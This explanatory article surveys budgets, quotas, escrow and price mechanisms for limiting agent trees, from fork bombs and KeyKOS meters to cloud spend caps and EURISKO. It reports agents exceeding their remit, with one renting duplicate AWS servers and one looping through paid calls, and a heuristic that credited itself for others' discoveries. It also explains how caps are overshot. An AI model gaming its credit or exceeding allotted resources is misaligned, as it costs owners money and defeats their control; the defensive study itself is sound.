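# Resource budgets and internal markets for controlling proliferating agent subprocesses

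## Why agent trees run away, and four ways to bound them

Resource budgets and internal markets limit how much computing, money and access an autonomous AI agent can use when it can start other agents. A budget fixes in advance what each agent may use, while a market charges agents for what they use, at prices that move with demand. Both ideas are older than today's agents. Operating systems have limited runaway programs for decades, and computer scientists were proposing markets for processor time in the 1980s. Language models added a kind of program that decides, while running, how many other programs to start.

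A language model is a program trained to continue text. It reads and writes in tokens, chunks of a few characters each, and the companies that run models usually charge by the token. A language-model agent runs such a model in a loop. The model reads a task, requests an action (a web search, a command, a call to a paid service), reads the result and requests the next action. This continues until the model judges the job finished, so the number of turns isn't fixed in advance.

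One of those actions can be spawning, which means starting a new process or agent, here called a child or subagent. Agents do this for two ordinary reasons. First, work that splits into parts finishes sooner when several agents do the parts at once. Second, a child saves space in its parent's context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at one time. A long job fills that window with old search results and error messages. A child starts with an empty window, so it can read fifty files and return a one-page answer without the parent having to hold the files. Heavy spawning therefore isn't by itself a sign that something has gone wrong.

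An agent together with every agent it started, directly or through others, makes up an agent tree. Suppose every agent starts b children (the fan-out) and this continues for d levels below the first agent, the root. Level k then holds b^k agents, and the full tree holds

1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1)

agents, for any b above 1. With three children each and two levels, that is (27 − 1)/2 = 13 agents. With five children and four levels it is (3,125 − 1)/4 = 781. Neither a five nor a four looks reckless in a settings file.

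Each of these agents has its own context window and uses tokens separately. Hemanth HM's *Building Kill-Switches for Autonomous AI Agents* sketches a coordinating agent that uses 30,000 tokens and four children that use between 40,000 and 80,000 each, for a total of 260,000 tokens on one software feature. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but they give a usable scale. At a round 50,000 tokens per agent, the 13-agent tree uses 650,000 tokens and the 781-agent tree about 39 million.

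Of the 781 agents, 625 are on the last level. Removing that level leaves 156 agents, while lowering the fan-out from five to four leaves 341, so depth is the first setting to watch.

### Three kinds of runaway

The formula describes trees that grow too many agents, but a few agents stuck in a loop can also run up a large bill, even if the tree doesn't grow. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026), a report on Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), describes such a case. Mandiant is Google's security consultancy, and its study covers enterprise AI security. According to published accounts, a financial-services company had an agent reconciling its accounting ledger. The agent encountered a corrupted null value, the formatting tool it called for help failed, and it kept trying to repair the record. Without any attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 paid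 calls in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000.

That is roughly $3.30 a call and more than four calls a second. A limit on the number of agents would not have helped, because there was only one.

Loops are also hard to recognise while they run, because a stuck agent looks much like a persistent one for the first few dozen calls. Hemanth HM's code flags an agent that calls the same tool with the same arguments three times in a row, but it misses an agent that changes the arguments slightly each time. Counting total consumption is cruder but catches both kinds of loop.

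Agents can also acquire resources that nobody allotted to them. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a case documented by the network engineer Lan Tian in May 2026. An operator gave an agent full access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and asked it to scan DN42, a hobbyist network made up mostly of very small machines. The agent rented five servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with load balancers, and then repeatedly reapplied its own setup template, which created duplicates of them all. A day later, the operator had been charged $6,531.30, which AWS afterwards reduced to $1,894. Community members estimated that a suitable machine would have cost $5 a month. The money was spent on servers, so a limit on the agent's tokens would have left nearly all of the spending uncapped.

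### Four instruments on one small tree

The 13-agent tree described earlier has a root, three children and nine grandchildren, with each agent expected to use about 50,000 tokens. A budget is the amount of a resource (tokens, money, time, calls) that a process or agent may consume. The owner gives this tree a budget of 1,000,000 tokens, comfortably more than the expected 650,000. Then one of the children, assigned to do research, gets stuck in a loop.

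A **quota** is a fixed ceiling on a count or a rate, and it doesn't reserve resources for any agent. If the quota is 13 agents alive at once, the system only has to track how many are running and refuse to start a fourteenth. This check needs little computation and stops explosive growth, but it doesn't stop the looping child, because the loop doesn't change the count. A tree could also run through thousands of short-lived agents with no more than 13 alive at any moment. A quota on rate, such as sixty calls a minute, slows a loop but doesn't end it.

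A **hard cap** is a limit at which work stops. If the cap is 1,000,000 tokens for the whole tree, the system must keep a running total of what all 13 agents have used. The cap limits the owner's loss to that budget, but the looping child can still use all that remains of it. When the total reaches the cap, the other twelve agents also stop, with their work unfinished.

Agents can exceed even this bound because they check the total before their calls are counted. If the total stands at 990,000 when all 13 agents check it, each finds room to start another call. If each call then uses 20,000 tokens, the tree finishes at 1,250,000, a quarter over its cap. Hemanth HM's budget check has a milder form of the same problem. It compares past usage with the limit before each call and adds the new usage afterwards, so an agent at 499,000 of 500,000 tokens may still begin a call of any size. The size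 of a call is also hard to predict. In Hemanth HM's example, a turn that produces 1,200 tokens of code may use 8,000 tokens of hidden reasoning.

The remedy is for the system to reserve the maximum an action could use before the action starts. If 10,000 tokens remain and a call could use 20,000, the system refuses the call. At settlement, once the actual usage is known, the system replaces the reservation with that figure and frees the difference. Total usage then cannot exceed the cap, provided no action can use more than its reserved maximum. Some of the budget sits idle until settlement, since most calls use less than their maximum.

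**Escrowed budget** prevents one child from using everyone's share. Escrow is budget that the system takes from the parent and holds exclusively for one child or action until it is spent or returned. The root might keep 100,000 tokens and place 300,000 in escrow for each of its three children. Each child keeps 90,000 of that and places 70,000 in escrow for each of its own three. The looping child now stops after spending its 90,000. The other eleven agents below the root, including the looping child's three children, still have their full allotments, and the root can use its 100,000 tokens to start a replacement.

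This works because of a conservation rule, under which agents can move or consume budget but can never create it below the root. Unspent, reserved and consumed tokens always add up to 1,000,000. This limits the number of agents without anyone having to choose a fan-out or a depth. If each agent consumes at least 10,000 tokens starting up and reading its instructions, this tree can contain at most 100 agents over its whole life. A full tree of 781 agents would have only about 1,280 tokens per agent, so the budget would run out long before the tree filled.

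Separate caps for each agent do not limit the tree's total spending unless each child's cap is deducted from its parent's budget, as in escrow. Hemanth HM's code assigns 50,000 tokens to a research agent, 100,000 to one that builds the user interface and 80,000 to one that builds the server side, but it deducts none of this from the parent. Each additional child therefore raises the total that the tree may spend. At 50,000 tokens each, 781 agents could use about 39 million tokens without exceeding their caps.

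Escrow requires more knowledge than a cap does, because the parent has to estimate how many tokens each child will need before the child starts work. The estimate will often be wrong. For example, a child that needs 120,000 tokens for legitimate work might halt at 90,000 while a sibling holds tokens it will never use. The parent can top up the first child from its own remainder without raising the total, but then somebody has to determine whether the child is working on a hard task or stuck in a loop.

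A **price mechanism** replaces the estimate by making processes pay for resources at prices that respond to demand. Suppose the model provider will run only four calls at a time for this owner, and all 13 agents want one. The price rises until only four agents are willing to pay it. The others wait, switch to a cheaper model or give up. The system needs only the agents' bids, not details of their tasks, but each agent must have some idea of what a call is worth to its own work.

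When demand reaches the limit, a market raises the price, but nothing has to stop. Prices ration a scarce resource among agents, but they cap total spending only if the currency obeys the conservation rule, with a fixed amount issued at the root. A market also doesn't stop the looping child from bidding as long as it has money. The child has become a parasite, a process that draws resources while returning nothing of value to those who fund it. Its bids count as demand like any others, so it wastes its own allotment and also raises the price for the twelve agents doing useful work.

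All of this depends on a meter and a gateway. The meter measures consumption and stops a process when its budget runs out. The gateway is the point that every resource request must pass through for a budget to limit it. The DN42 agent held credentials that let it rent servers directly, so even a flawless meter on its model calls would have recorded only modest usage that evening and missed the server rentals.

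### Why an alert is not a cap

Many owners of cloud accounts rely on alerts, which are weaker than any of these instruments. An alert reports that spending has passed a threshold, but someone else has to stop it. The loss then depends on the rate of spending multiplied by the time before someone acts. The accounting agent spent at least $830 a minute. If an alert had arrived immediately and the person receiving it had needed half an hour to see it and find the off switch, it would have saved less than half the money.

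Spending alerts rarely arrive at once. AWS cost data lags by up to 24 hours, according to InfoQ, and AWS's older budget tool relies on that data, so even its automatic responses come after the money is spent. The DN42 operator and a three-person agency both found out from credit card charges. The agency's stolen keys had run up $14,000 of model usage in a day, against a normal monthly bill of $10 to $15. AWS's activity log records a server launch within minutes, while the server's cost shows up a day later. InfoQ therefore recommends alerts on launches and rules that forbid expensive server types. The rules are stronger than the alerts because they act before the purchase and need no price data.

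In *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, Willison (2026) argued in October that every pay-by-usage service should cut customers off at a set monthly sum unless they tick a box to remove the cap. Willison, a programmer who writes widely about language models, reasons that coding agents have made it much easier to start running useful code, and that such code sometimes costs money, through paid services, hosted applications or extra storage and computing. A warning email isn't enough, because the customer may be asleep when it arrives. Businesses don't want their applications to return errors because a budget ran out, but Willison expects most of them to prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. That is a guess, and a busy online shop might well lose more than $10,000 in an outage, but such a shop can choose to remove the cap. The argument for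 a default cap is stronger for agent trees, because stopping one usually does no more harm than leaving a task unfinished.

Two of the largest cloud providers moved this way in 2026. In July, *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) announced spend caps in public preview. A customer sets a monthly sum for one service within one project, and Google pauses new usage of that service when estimated costs pass that sum. Google uses estimates because final costs take too long, and Nambi puts the delay for AI services at minutes. That is far better than a day, but at the accounting agent's rate, five minutes of spending still comes to about $4,200. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* states that requests already under way run to completion and that the customer pays for any overshoot, and it suggests setting the cap slightly below the true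 limit. If a customer lifts the cap by hand, it stays off for the rest of the month unless they raise the amount.

The Google caps cover the Gemini models, Google's agent platform and two services for running code. They don't cover rented virtual machines, so they would not have stopped an agent from renting them as in the DN42 case. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* describes a second ceiling, a maximum monthly spend for each billing account, which customers don't choose. This ceiling rises automatically as usage grows and the payment history lengthens, so it does little to limit a tree that grows slowly.

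AWS followed on 16 September with a limit that covers a whole project, including its servers, though only some customers could use it in early October. AWS sends notices at 50, 75 and 90 percent of the limit, then pauses the project and stops all its resources. Customers can opt into earlier steps, such as blocking new resources about seven days before the project is expected to reach the limit. A schedule measured in days suits a bill that rises slowly, but the accounting agent finished within an hour.

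A hard stop can destroy the owner's work. One of the optional AWS steps shuts down the most expensive resources, which for a customized model means deleting the trained weights. If the owner of a paused project does nothing for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the project's data. AWS also refuses limits below its own estimate of the month's likely spending, so an owner whose agents have already rented many servers has to shut some down before setting a low limit.

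Both companies apply their caps to a whole project, not to individual agents. If the 13-agent tree ran under such a cap, the looping child could use up the month's allowance, and the resulting pause would also cut off the other twelve agents and anything else in the project that used the same service.

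## Process limits in operating systems: fork bombs, KeyKOS meters and Linux control groups

The simplest runaway tree is the fork bomb, a program that does nothing but start copies of itself. On Unix and related systems such as Linux, a running program is called a process. A process starts another by calling fork, a request to the kernel (the core of the operating system) for a near-identical copy of itself, and both copies continue from the same point. If every copy calls fork again, one process becomes two, then four, then eight. After 15 rounds, which take 0.15 seconds at 10 milliseconds each, there are 32,768 processes, a number that was for many years Linux's default limit on process identifiers.

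Nobody can then start a new program, including most of the commands an administrator would use to investigate. A shell that was already open can usually still kill a process by its number. But each kill frees a slot, and one of the thousands of surviving copies, which are all calling fork repeatedly, takes it almost at once. Even if the administrator killed all the copies but one, the table would be full again 0.15 seconds later. Freezing the copies before killing any does work. A frozen process can't fork but keeps its slot, so the number of active copies can only fall. Once they are all frozen, the administrator can kill them in any order.

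### The limit per user

Unix systems guard against fork bombs with a quota called RLIMIT_NPROC. Each process has its own value for this limit, which its children inherit. When a process calls fork, Linux counts the processes that belong to the same user, including threads. If the count has reached the limit, fork returns an error, but existing processes keep running. With a limit of 1,000, a fork bomb grows to just under 1,000 copies, which then waste processor time on failed calls to fork. Other users can still start programs, and an administrator, who is exempt from the limit, can log in and clean up.

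Counting processes by user protects users from one another, but it doesn't limit a single program and its descendants. Suppose a user already has 60 processes running and wants to hold an agent to 50. If the user sets the agent's limit to 50, its first fork fails, because the kernel compares the limit with all of the user's processes. A limit of 110 initially leaves room for 50. If the user then closes 40 other processes, the agent can grow to 90. If the user instead opens 50 more, the agent can't start any.

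The owner could give the agent its own account, so that the limit applies only to the agent's process tree. But the agent can't do the same for each of its children, because creating accounts requires administrator rights, and an agent with those rights is exempt from the limit.

### KeyKOS meters

KeyKOS, an operating system that Tymshare began developing in 1975, attached the limit to the tree itself. Tymshare sold time on its computers to customers who had no reason to trust each other. According to *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture*, by Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues, the original requirements included more accurate accounting than any then available. KeyKOS has run commercial applications since January 1983.

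A KeyKOS program can act only through keys, which are unforgeable tokens that each give a specific authority over a specific object. The right to use the processor is one of these authorities. Hardy (1985) describes the arrangement in *KeyKOS Architecture*. The kernel maintains a primordial meter that never runs out. Anyone who holds a key to a meter can build meters below it, each with a counter and a link to its superior. A domain, roughly what Unix calls a process, can run only if it holds a key to a meter whose chain of superiors leads up to the primordial one. While the domain runs, the kernel deducts the time from the domain's meter and from every superior in the chain.

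Suppose a customer's meter holds 100 seconds, a project's meter below it holds 60, and a job's meter below that holds 20. The job starts a child process and gives it a meter that also holds 20 seconds.

| Seconds left on the meter of | Customer | Project | Job | Child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| After the job runs for 15 seconds | 85 | 45 | 5 | 20 |
| After the child runs for 5 seconds | 80 | 40 | 0 | 15 |

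The child now stops, although its own meter still reads 15 seconds, because the job's meter above it is empty. Even if the job had created a thousand inferior meters reading 20 seconds each, the job and its descendants would still have received only 20 seconds in total. This is the conservation rule, and the kernel enforces it without needing a count of processes or a record of which process started which.

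When a meter reaches zero, its domain stops, "but no information is destroyed", as Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues write in *Security in KeyKOS*. Adding time to the meter lets the domain continue. KeyKOS saved the state of every program to disk every few minutes, so a stopped domain could survive even a power failure. Because a stop only delays the work, an owner can set a hard cap close to the expected use. This is riskier on a service such as AWS, where a stop can destroy work.

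Each meter can have a keeper, a program outside the kernel that determines whether to grant more time. The kernel calls the keeper when the meter's counter reaches zero. According to Hardy, the keeper receives one key to refill the meter and another to restart the stopped domain. An owner can therefore write any policy into the keeper, from refusing more time to sending a message that asks somebody to pay.

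Meters had two weaknesses that matter for agent trees. The first is that a tree could push work onto a shared service, and the processor time would count against the service owner's meter. This is because a called domain runs on its own meter, according to the computer scientist Mark Miller, who was answering a question Schnabel (2019) put to a mailing list in *Questions about KeyKOS*. Miller knew KeyKOS from reading and discussion and had never used it, but Bill Frantz, one of its original developers, confirmed many of his answers and didn't dispute this one.

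The second weakness is that meters limit how much time a tree gets but are a poor way to choose which process runs next. In *Questions regarding KeyKOS, EROS, CapROS* (Shah 2026), Jonathan Shapiro, who worked on the successor system EROS, explained that the counts on sibling meters were meant to imply proportional shares of their superior's time. Researchers in the 1990s looked for fair ways to do this without much success. Meters also did not guarantee when a process would start, and they worked badly on machines with several processors. Shapiro thought even then that something had to replace them, and Hardy reluctantly agreed. Most of this criticism concerns the order and timing of work and does not undermine the cap on total use. The exception is Shapiro's remark that the meter hierarchy had no bound, which let clever abusers interfere with scheduling. A system that lets agents create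 accounts below their own probably needs to limit those too.

### Space banks

Storage in KeyKOS came from space banks. In an example from Bomberger and colleagues, a department that had bought a megabyte received a bank with 256 pages of 4,096 bytes each. The holder of a bank could create inferior banks with their own limits, and Hardy writes that it is as if the inferior bank had bought its material from the superior one. A bank gave out each page only once and returned an error when it had none left.

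Storage can be reused once a program has finished with it, but processor time can't. A bank therefore limits how much storage a tree holds at any moment, and a program could keep its 256 pages for years. In the thread that Schnabel started, Miller recalled that KeyKOS had no built-in way to measure memory used over time. A seller who wanted to charge for duration had to rent out the memory and then take it back from the renter.

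Banks also limited the number of processes. They supplied nodes, which were small containers for keys, as well as pages. A domain in the 1986 version consisted of three nodes, so a bank with 300 nodes could support at most 100 domains, and fewer in practice because address spaces also needed nodes.

Another order on a bank reclaims every page and node ever allocated from it, which solves the problem of killing a fork bomb. If an owner has made a process tree draw all its pages and nodes from one bank, a single call takes them from every process in the tree, however many there are. The processes can't create replacements because they have no nodes left to build them with.

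### Lottery scheduling

The simplest way to share a processor is round robin, which gives every process a turn of equal length. This rewards programs for splitting themselves into more processes, a flaw criticized in the agoric proposals of 1988. If ten programs run as one process each and one of them starts nine copies of itself, its share of processor time rises from 10 percent to 53 percent (10 of every 19 turns).

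Waldspurger and Weihl's *Lottery Scheduling* (1994) proposed a different basis for the shares, in which processes hold tickets. For each slice of processor time, the scheduler draws a ticket at random and runs the process that holds it. A process with t of the T tickets in the draw wins with probability p = t/T, so over n draws it wins np times on average, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). A process with a quarter of the tickets wins an average of 25 times in 100 draws, with a standard deviation of about 4, and 2,500 times in 10,000 draws, with a standard deviation of about 43. Its actual share can therefore be well off a quarter over a fraction of a second, but it becomes accurate over minutes.

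A parent process needs tickets for its children, and the easiest way to get them is to issue new ones. This causes inflation, which lowers the value of every existing ticket. Waldspurger and Weihl contain the inflation with currencies, which are local kinds of ticket, each backed by a fixed number of tickets in a base currency that the whole machine shares. Issuing more local tickets lowers the value of each one, but their total value can't exceed the backing.

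Sullivan and Seltzer, in *Isolation with Flexibility*, give an example that suits a spawning process. The machine has 400 base tickets, and 100 of them back a currency belonging to a user named Bob. Bob's currency has issued 300 tickets, 100 to a process called task2 and 200 to task3. Task3 therefore has two thirds of Bob's quarter, which is a sixth of the machine. Suppose task3 starts nine children and issues each of them as many tickets as it holds itself. The share of the machine that task3 and its children then receive depends on the currency in which it issues those tickets.

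| Share of the processor | Before spawning | Tickets issued in the base currency | Tickets issued in Bob's currency | Tickets issued in task3's own currency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task3 and its children | 16.7% | 66.7% | 23.8% | 16.7% |
| Task2 | 8.3% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| All other users | 75.0% | 30.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

With base tickets, task3 takes two thirds of the machine by spawning. With Bob's currency, the spawning increases the number of tickets in that currency from 300 to 2,100. The other users keep their 75 percent, so only task2 loses, and it gets even less than under general inflation. In the last column, 200 of Bob's tickets back a currency for task3 alone, so task3's children dilute only each other and their parent. Agent trees therefore need a separate currency for every agent with permission to spawn, not just a boundary around each user.

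Another way to protect task2 is to use Sullivan and Seltzer's hard tickets, which keep a fixed percentage of a currency's value however many ordinary tickets it issues later. Their design also gives each currency permissions, including one that controls who may issue its tickets, and limits each ticket to one resource, such as processor time or memory. If tickets were interchangeable, a process could move all of its tickets from one resource to another. This would change the total competing for each resource and disturb processes outside the currency. An agent budget that mixes tokens, money and storage in one unit could have the same problem.

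Gibson and coauthors found that a straightforward version of lottery scheduling was less responsive than the existing scheduler of FreeBSD, a Unix system, when interactive programs ran beside heavy computation. They had to adjust the tickets dynamically to compensate.

A more basic limit is that a winning ticket can be drawn again, so tickets limit how fast a process tree uses processor time but not the total it uses. A fork bomb in Bob's currency would run for as long as the machine did, on a quarter of the processor or on all of it when everyone else was idle, and it would still fill the process table.

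### Resource containers and control groups

All these schemes must charge resource use to some unit, and the process is often the wrong one. One web server process may handle a thousand visitors, and one visitor's request may involve several processes. *Resource containers* (Banga, 1998) separates the unit that runs from the unit that is charged. A resource container is an account for one activity, such as serving one visitor. A thread, the part of a process that executes instructions, can switch containers when it switches activities, and the kernel charges its work to the current container. This includes work inside the kernel, such as handling network traffic, which ordinary systems often charged to the wrong process or to none. Banga tested a prototype built into Digital UNIX, a commercial Unix system, and reports that it solved these problems.

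This addresses the shared services that KeyKOS left on their own meters, provided the service switches to its client's container before starting work. seL4, a small kernel used in safety-critical machines, makes the switch part of the call. Gernot Heiser, who works on seL4, explained in the thread begun by Shah that a server without its own time budget can run on the calling client's budget, which returns to the client when the call ends. An agent tree that relies on a common search service or code runner needs something similar, or agents can use the service to exceed their own budgets.

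Resource containers also form a hierarchy in which the parent's limits constrain its children. But if a parent container disappears, its children continue without its limit. A KeyKOS domain whose parent meter disappeared would stop, because its own meter would no longer connect to the primordial one. Stopping is the safer default for a tree of processes that may be multiplying.

Linux gained a similar mechanism, control groups, in 2008. A control group is a set of processes, and groups can contain other groups. A new process starts in its parent's group unless someone places it elsewhere, so a program's descendants normally stay together even if they run under different user accounts. Separate controllers limit different resources, such as processor time and memory. The pids controller, added in 2015, limits the number of processes. When a process calls fork, the kernel checks the process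 count in its group and every group above it, and returns an error if any of them has reached its limit.

A control group can limit a whole process tree, which RLIMIT_NPROC couldn't do. The user from the earlier example can put the agent in a group with a limit of 50, and programs outside the group don't count toward it. Since 2021, an administrator has also been able to kill a whole group by writing to a single file, including any processes forked during the kill.

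A new group has no limit of its own until someone sets one. The controller checks the limit only when a process forks, so anyone with permission to move running processes into a group can take it over its limit. Like any quota on processes alive at once, it also doesn't limit how many are created over time. A group of 50 that replaces each process after a tenth of a second creates 1.8 million an hour.

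### A ceiling is not an escrow

Suppose an owner gives a control group a limit of 100 processes and creates two groups inside it, one for a research agent and one for a coding agent, each with a limit of 80. Linux accepts this even though the two limits add up to 160. The kernel also checks the parent's count, which keeps the total within 100. But if the research agent is running 80 processes, the coding agent can run only 20, even though its own limit is 80.

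An escrow would have held the coding agent's share for it. A ceiling only promises that a child won't get more than a certain amount, and the promise doesn't help the child when a sibling has been there first. If the parent's limit is P, each child i has a ceiling cᵢ and the parent uses nothing itself, then child i can count on

min(cᵢ, max(0, P − the sum of the other children's ceilings))

and no more. With two children at 80 under a limit of 100, each can count on 20. With three at 80, each can count on nothing. Only when the ceilings add up to no more than P can every child count on its full amount, and the ceilings then work as an escrow as long as nobody raises them or adds another child.

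KeyKOS meters were ceilings too, as the example of a child with 20 seconds under a job with 20 showed. In the thread that Schnabel started, Miller wrote that a parent could set up a meter for its child that showed more time than the parent itself had left. Any time the child used still came out of the parent's meter too. Miller compared this to fractional reserve banking, in which a bank owes its depositors more than it has in the vault. Frantz added that the kernel called the keeper of whichever meter had run out, so when an ancestor's meter was empty, the ancestor's keeper, not the child's, decided whether to grant more time.

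Over-promising lets agents use capacity that would otherwise sit idle. If the two agents each need 80 processes only occasionally, and seldom at the same time, ceilings of 80 serve both well, while an escrow of 50 each would block work with half the machine idle. Airlines overbook flights for the same reason. Over-promising fails when both agents need many processes at the same time, and a runaway child keeps demanding as many as it can get. Ceilings therefore suit children that an owner trusts to stay near their usual needs, but if one child might loop, its siblings need an escrow.

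seL4 goes further and doesn't let a process divide its time at all. A thread there needs a budget of so much time in each period, for example 3 microseconds in every 10, and only the holder of a special key for each processor can assign one. According to Heiser, a thread can't pass a fraction of its budget to a new child's budget. Heiser has thought that this might be useful but hasn't yet seen a convincing need. One difficulty is that every split loses some time to switching between tasks. Agents pay a similar toll in start-up tokens.

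### Charging model calls up the tree

Process limits don't cover most of the resources a language-model agent uses. The model runs on a provider's computers, and the agent's local process uses almost no processor time while it waits for a response. A dozen subagents may also run as threads of one process, or as jobs on a remote service that a local control group can't limit. An agent tree therefore needs a meter that counts model calls and tokens.

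Zhang (2026) builds one in *Agent libOS*. Agent libOS is a runtime, a layer of software between agents and everything they act on. It treats each agent as a process with a parent and sets budgets for model calls, tool calls, bytes read and written, processor time and several other quantities. As in KeyKOS, usage counts against the budgets of the agent that acts and all its ancestors.

Each model call begins with a preflight check, which rejects calls that don't fit the budget but doesn't reserve any of it. The runtime then reserves budget for the call and saves the reservation to disk before contacting the provider. It settles the reservation when the call ends.

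Suppose the root has 100,000 tokens left and two children, each with a ceiling of 80,000, want to make calls that could use 60,000 each. Both calls pass the preflight check. The first child's reservation leaves the root with 40,000 unreserved tokens, so the runtime refuses the second reservation, even though it is within that child's own ceiling. If the first call uses only 25,000 tokens, settlement brings the root back to 75,000, and the second child can make its call.

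After a crash, the runtime releases the reservation for a call if it can show that the call never started. If the call may have gone out but no answer came back, the runtime charges the maximum unless it has a better measurement. It also does not repeat the call automatically, since the provider may already have acted on it. These rules may overcharge, which is better for enforcing a cap than undercharging, but an agent on an unreliable network could lose much of its budget to calls that did nothing.

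Agent libOS also prevents agents from gaining budget by restarting from checkpoints, a problem the older systems didn't have to consider in this form. An agent can save its state as a checkpoint and start a copy from it later. If each copy kept the budget recorded in the checkpoint, an agent could save itself with 50,000 tokens and start ten copies to get 500,000. Instead, the runtime reserves each copy's budget out of what its current parent has left.

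If a call fails on the network and the runtime retries it, Zhang counts both attempts as one logical call, so the counts may not match the provider's bill. In the main set of runs with a real model, 189 logical calls took 195 attempts, a gap of about 3 percent. The budgets don't cover money, so an owner who wants to cap spending has to convert tokens at the current price and leave some margin.

The evaluation supports the runtime as a whole more than its budgets. In 33 scripted tasks run without a model, the full system passed every safety check and allowed none of the unauthorised effects attempted. Three simpler wrappers around the same tools passed the safety checks on 13 of the 33. Zhang then removed parts of the runtime one at a time. Without the rule that a forked child gets no more authority than its parent, one unauthorised effect got through. Zhang didn't remove the budgets, so the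 comparison doesn't measure what they contribute.

With a real model, all 12 runs of four practical workflows (repository maintenance, browsing, research and data analysis) met both their safety and their usefulness criteria. They used about 4.2 million tokens, or about 350,000 per run. None of the workflows was designed to multiply agents. Zhang also crashed the runtime at six points in a task and restarted it, and it recovered correctly each time. Budgets depend on this recovery, because a reservation lost in a crash would let the tree spend the same tokens twice. Zhang makes no claim about speed, so the slowdown from charging every ancestor in a deep tree is unknown.

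### What the meter doesn't record

KeyKOS ran commercial work from 1983 under a rule that processes could not evade by creating more processes, and Agent libOS shows that the same rule can apply to tokens. If every request passes through a gateway that charges it to all of the agent's ancestors, the root's budget limits what the whole tree can use. This limit holds even if the agents below the root are faulty or hostile, because it doesn't rely on their cooperation.

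Deciding which process should get a refill is much harder. Suppose two processes have each used 60 seconds and stopped at zero. One was two seconds from finishing a long calculation, and the other had been in an endless loop since the first second. The keeper can refill a meter and restart its process, but it cannot tell from the meters which process to restart. Always refilling would remove the cap, and never refilling would lose the calculation. The owner can set a rule, such as allowing two refills and then asking a person, but a looping process will use both refills before anyone looks at it. To do better, the keeper needs some measure of the work's value from outside the meter.

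## EURISKO and the Hayek machine: programs that compete for credit

A program can score its processes on what they have achieved so far and give more time to those with the best scores. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived such a program, EURISKO, in 1976. It searched for new ideas in fields such as set theory, chip design and war games. One of its rules reached a near-perfect score by assigning itself credit for other rules' discoveries.

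### A rule that credited itself

EURISKO used heuristics, rules of thumb such as "if an operation has often succeeded, try a more general version of it". Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a record for each heuristic that included a score from 0 to 1,000, called its Worth. The score reflected, among other things, how little processor time the heuristic had wasted and how often changes to it had proved fruitful. When several heuristics applied to a task, EURISKO gave priority to those with a higher Worth, but also to faster and more specific ones.

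Some heuristics, called meta-heuristics, created new heuristics, usually by altering old ones, and evaluated the results. The meta-heuristics never changed in AM, Lenat's earlier program, but in EURISKO he put all the heuristics on one level so any of them could alter any other.

The program was good at finding loopholes. In 1981 and 1982 it won a national tournament in which players designed fleets of futuristic warships on a budget of a trillion credits. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit then left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat admits that most of these discoveries concerned details of the game's rules and would have been little use to a real navy.

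EURISKO's search also found a loophole in its own scoring. H59, one of the first heuristics EURISKO wrote, quickly reached almost the highest possible Worth, and at first Lenat couldn't see why. H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a new conjecture with a high Worth.

Miller and Drexler (1988) retell the story with small changes in *Comparative Ecology*. (Mark Miller also answered the questions about KeyKOS; Eric Drexler was then at MIT.) They call the score "interestingness", and say that the heuristic reached the maximum and claimed to have created other heuristics, whereas Lenat wrote of conjectures. They also say that interestingness determined how processing was shared out. Lenat's paper supports a weaker link, since Worth was only one of several factors. H59 certainly got credit it hadn't earned, but Lenat's paper gives no figure for the processor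 time it consumed, so the effect of that credit on its share of processing is unknown.

Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent, because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code and therefore to any safeguard in it. He eventually added a small layer of protected code that the rest of the program could not modify. He also reviewed the heuristics by hand. While working on the fleets, he went through them after every twelve hours or so of machine time, deleting the bad ones and rewarding the good ones. He later claimed about 60 percent of the credit for the tournament win.

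As Miller and Drexler point out, the protected layer stops parasites only if it contains every rule that can award a score. Those rules then cannot improve or adapt to new tricks, so EURISKO loses much of the flexibility that set it apart from AM.

### Claims from nothing

Miller and Drexler attribute the problem to heuristics being able to create claims on the machine's resources from nothing by asserting value, taking those resources almost entirely from others. Banning heuristics from scoring themselves wouldn't solve this. If a judge regularly gives one heuristic high scores, both gain when that heuristic passes some of the resulting resources back to the judge. The judge would give the high scores anyway, but the returned resources increase its influence, which makes its next high score worth more.

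Their remedy is a currency that heuristics can pay to one another but cannot create. Each heuristic has to pay for its processing and for any service it gets from others. Suppose three heuristics, A, B and C, form a conspiracy in which they only buy worthless services from each other. Each starts with 100 credits, and a turn of processing costs 5.

| Credits held by | A | B | C | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
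| At the start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| After A pays B 50, B pays C 20 and C pays A 10 | 60 | 130 | 110 | 300 |
| After each pays 5 for processing | 55 | 125 | 105 | 285 |

The payments inside the group cancel, because whatever one member pays, another receives. So at any time

group's wealth = starting wealth + income from outsiders − payments to outsiders.

Without income from outsiders, the group's 300 credits buy 60 turns of processing, however the members move them around. To keep all three members running, the group needs 15 credits a round from outside. If the members had awarded each other points instead, the same three transfers would have added 80 points to the group's total every round, because awarding points takes none from the giver. Credits limit a judge with one favourite and a ring of a thousand in the same way, and nobody has to find out who belongs to the ring.

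Conservation alone wouldn't have stopped H59. In the market-based EURISKO that Miller and Drexler sketch, a heuristic's creators hold shares in it and split its royalties under a contract made in advance. If a heuristic earns 90 credits for two creators, each receives 45. If H59 could write itself into the contract, each of the three would receive 30. The total would still be 90, so conservation would hold, but H59 would have taken 30 credits for nothing. Preventing this requires a rule that no program can take or alter what belongs to another. Miller and Drexler include such a rule and want the system to enforce it as strictly as a law of physics.

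New money enters this market only from outside, for example from users who pay for results. These funders resemble Lenat's protected layer, but they judge only end results. Judges of intermediate work can operate inside the market, where they can improve, compete and go broke like any other participant, so only the ledger, the ownership rules and the funders' test of success have to stay fixed.

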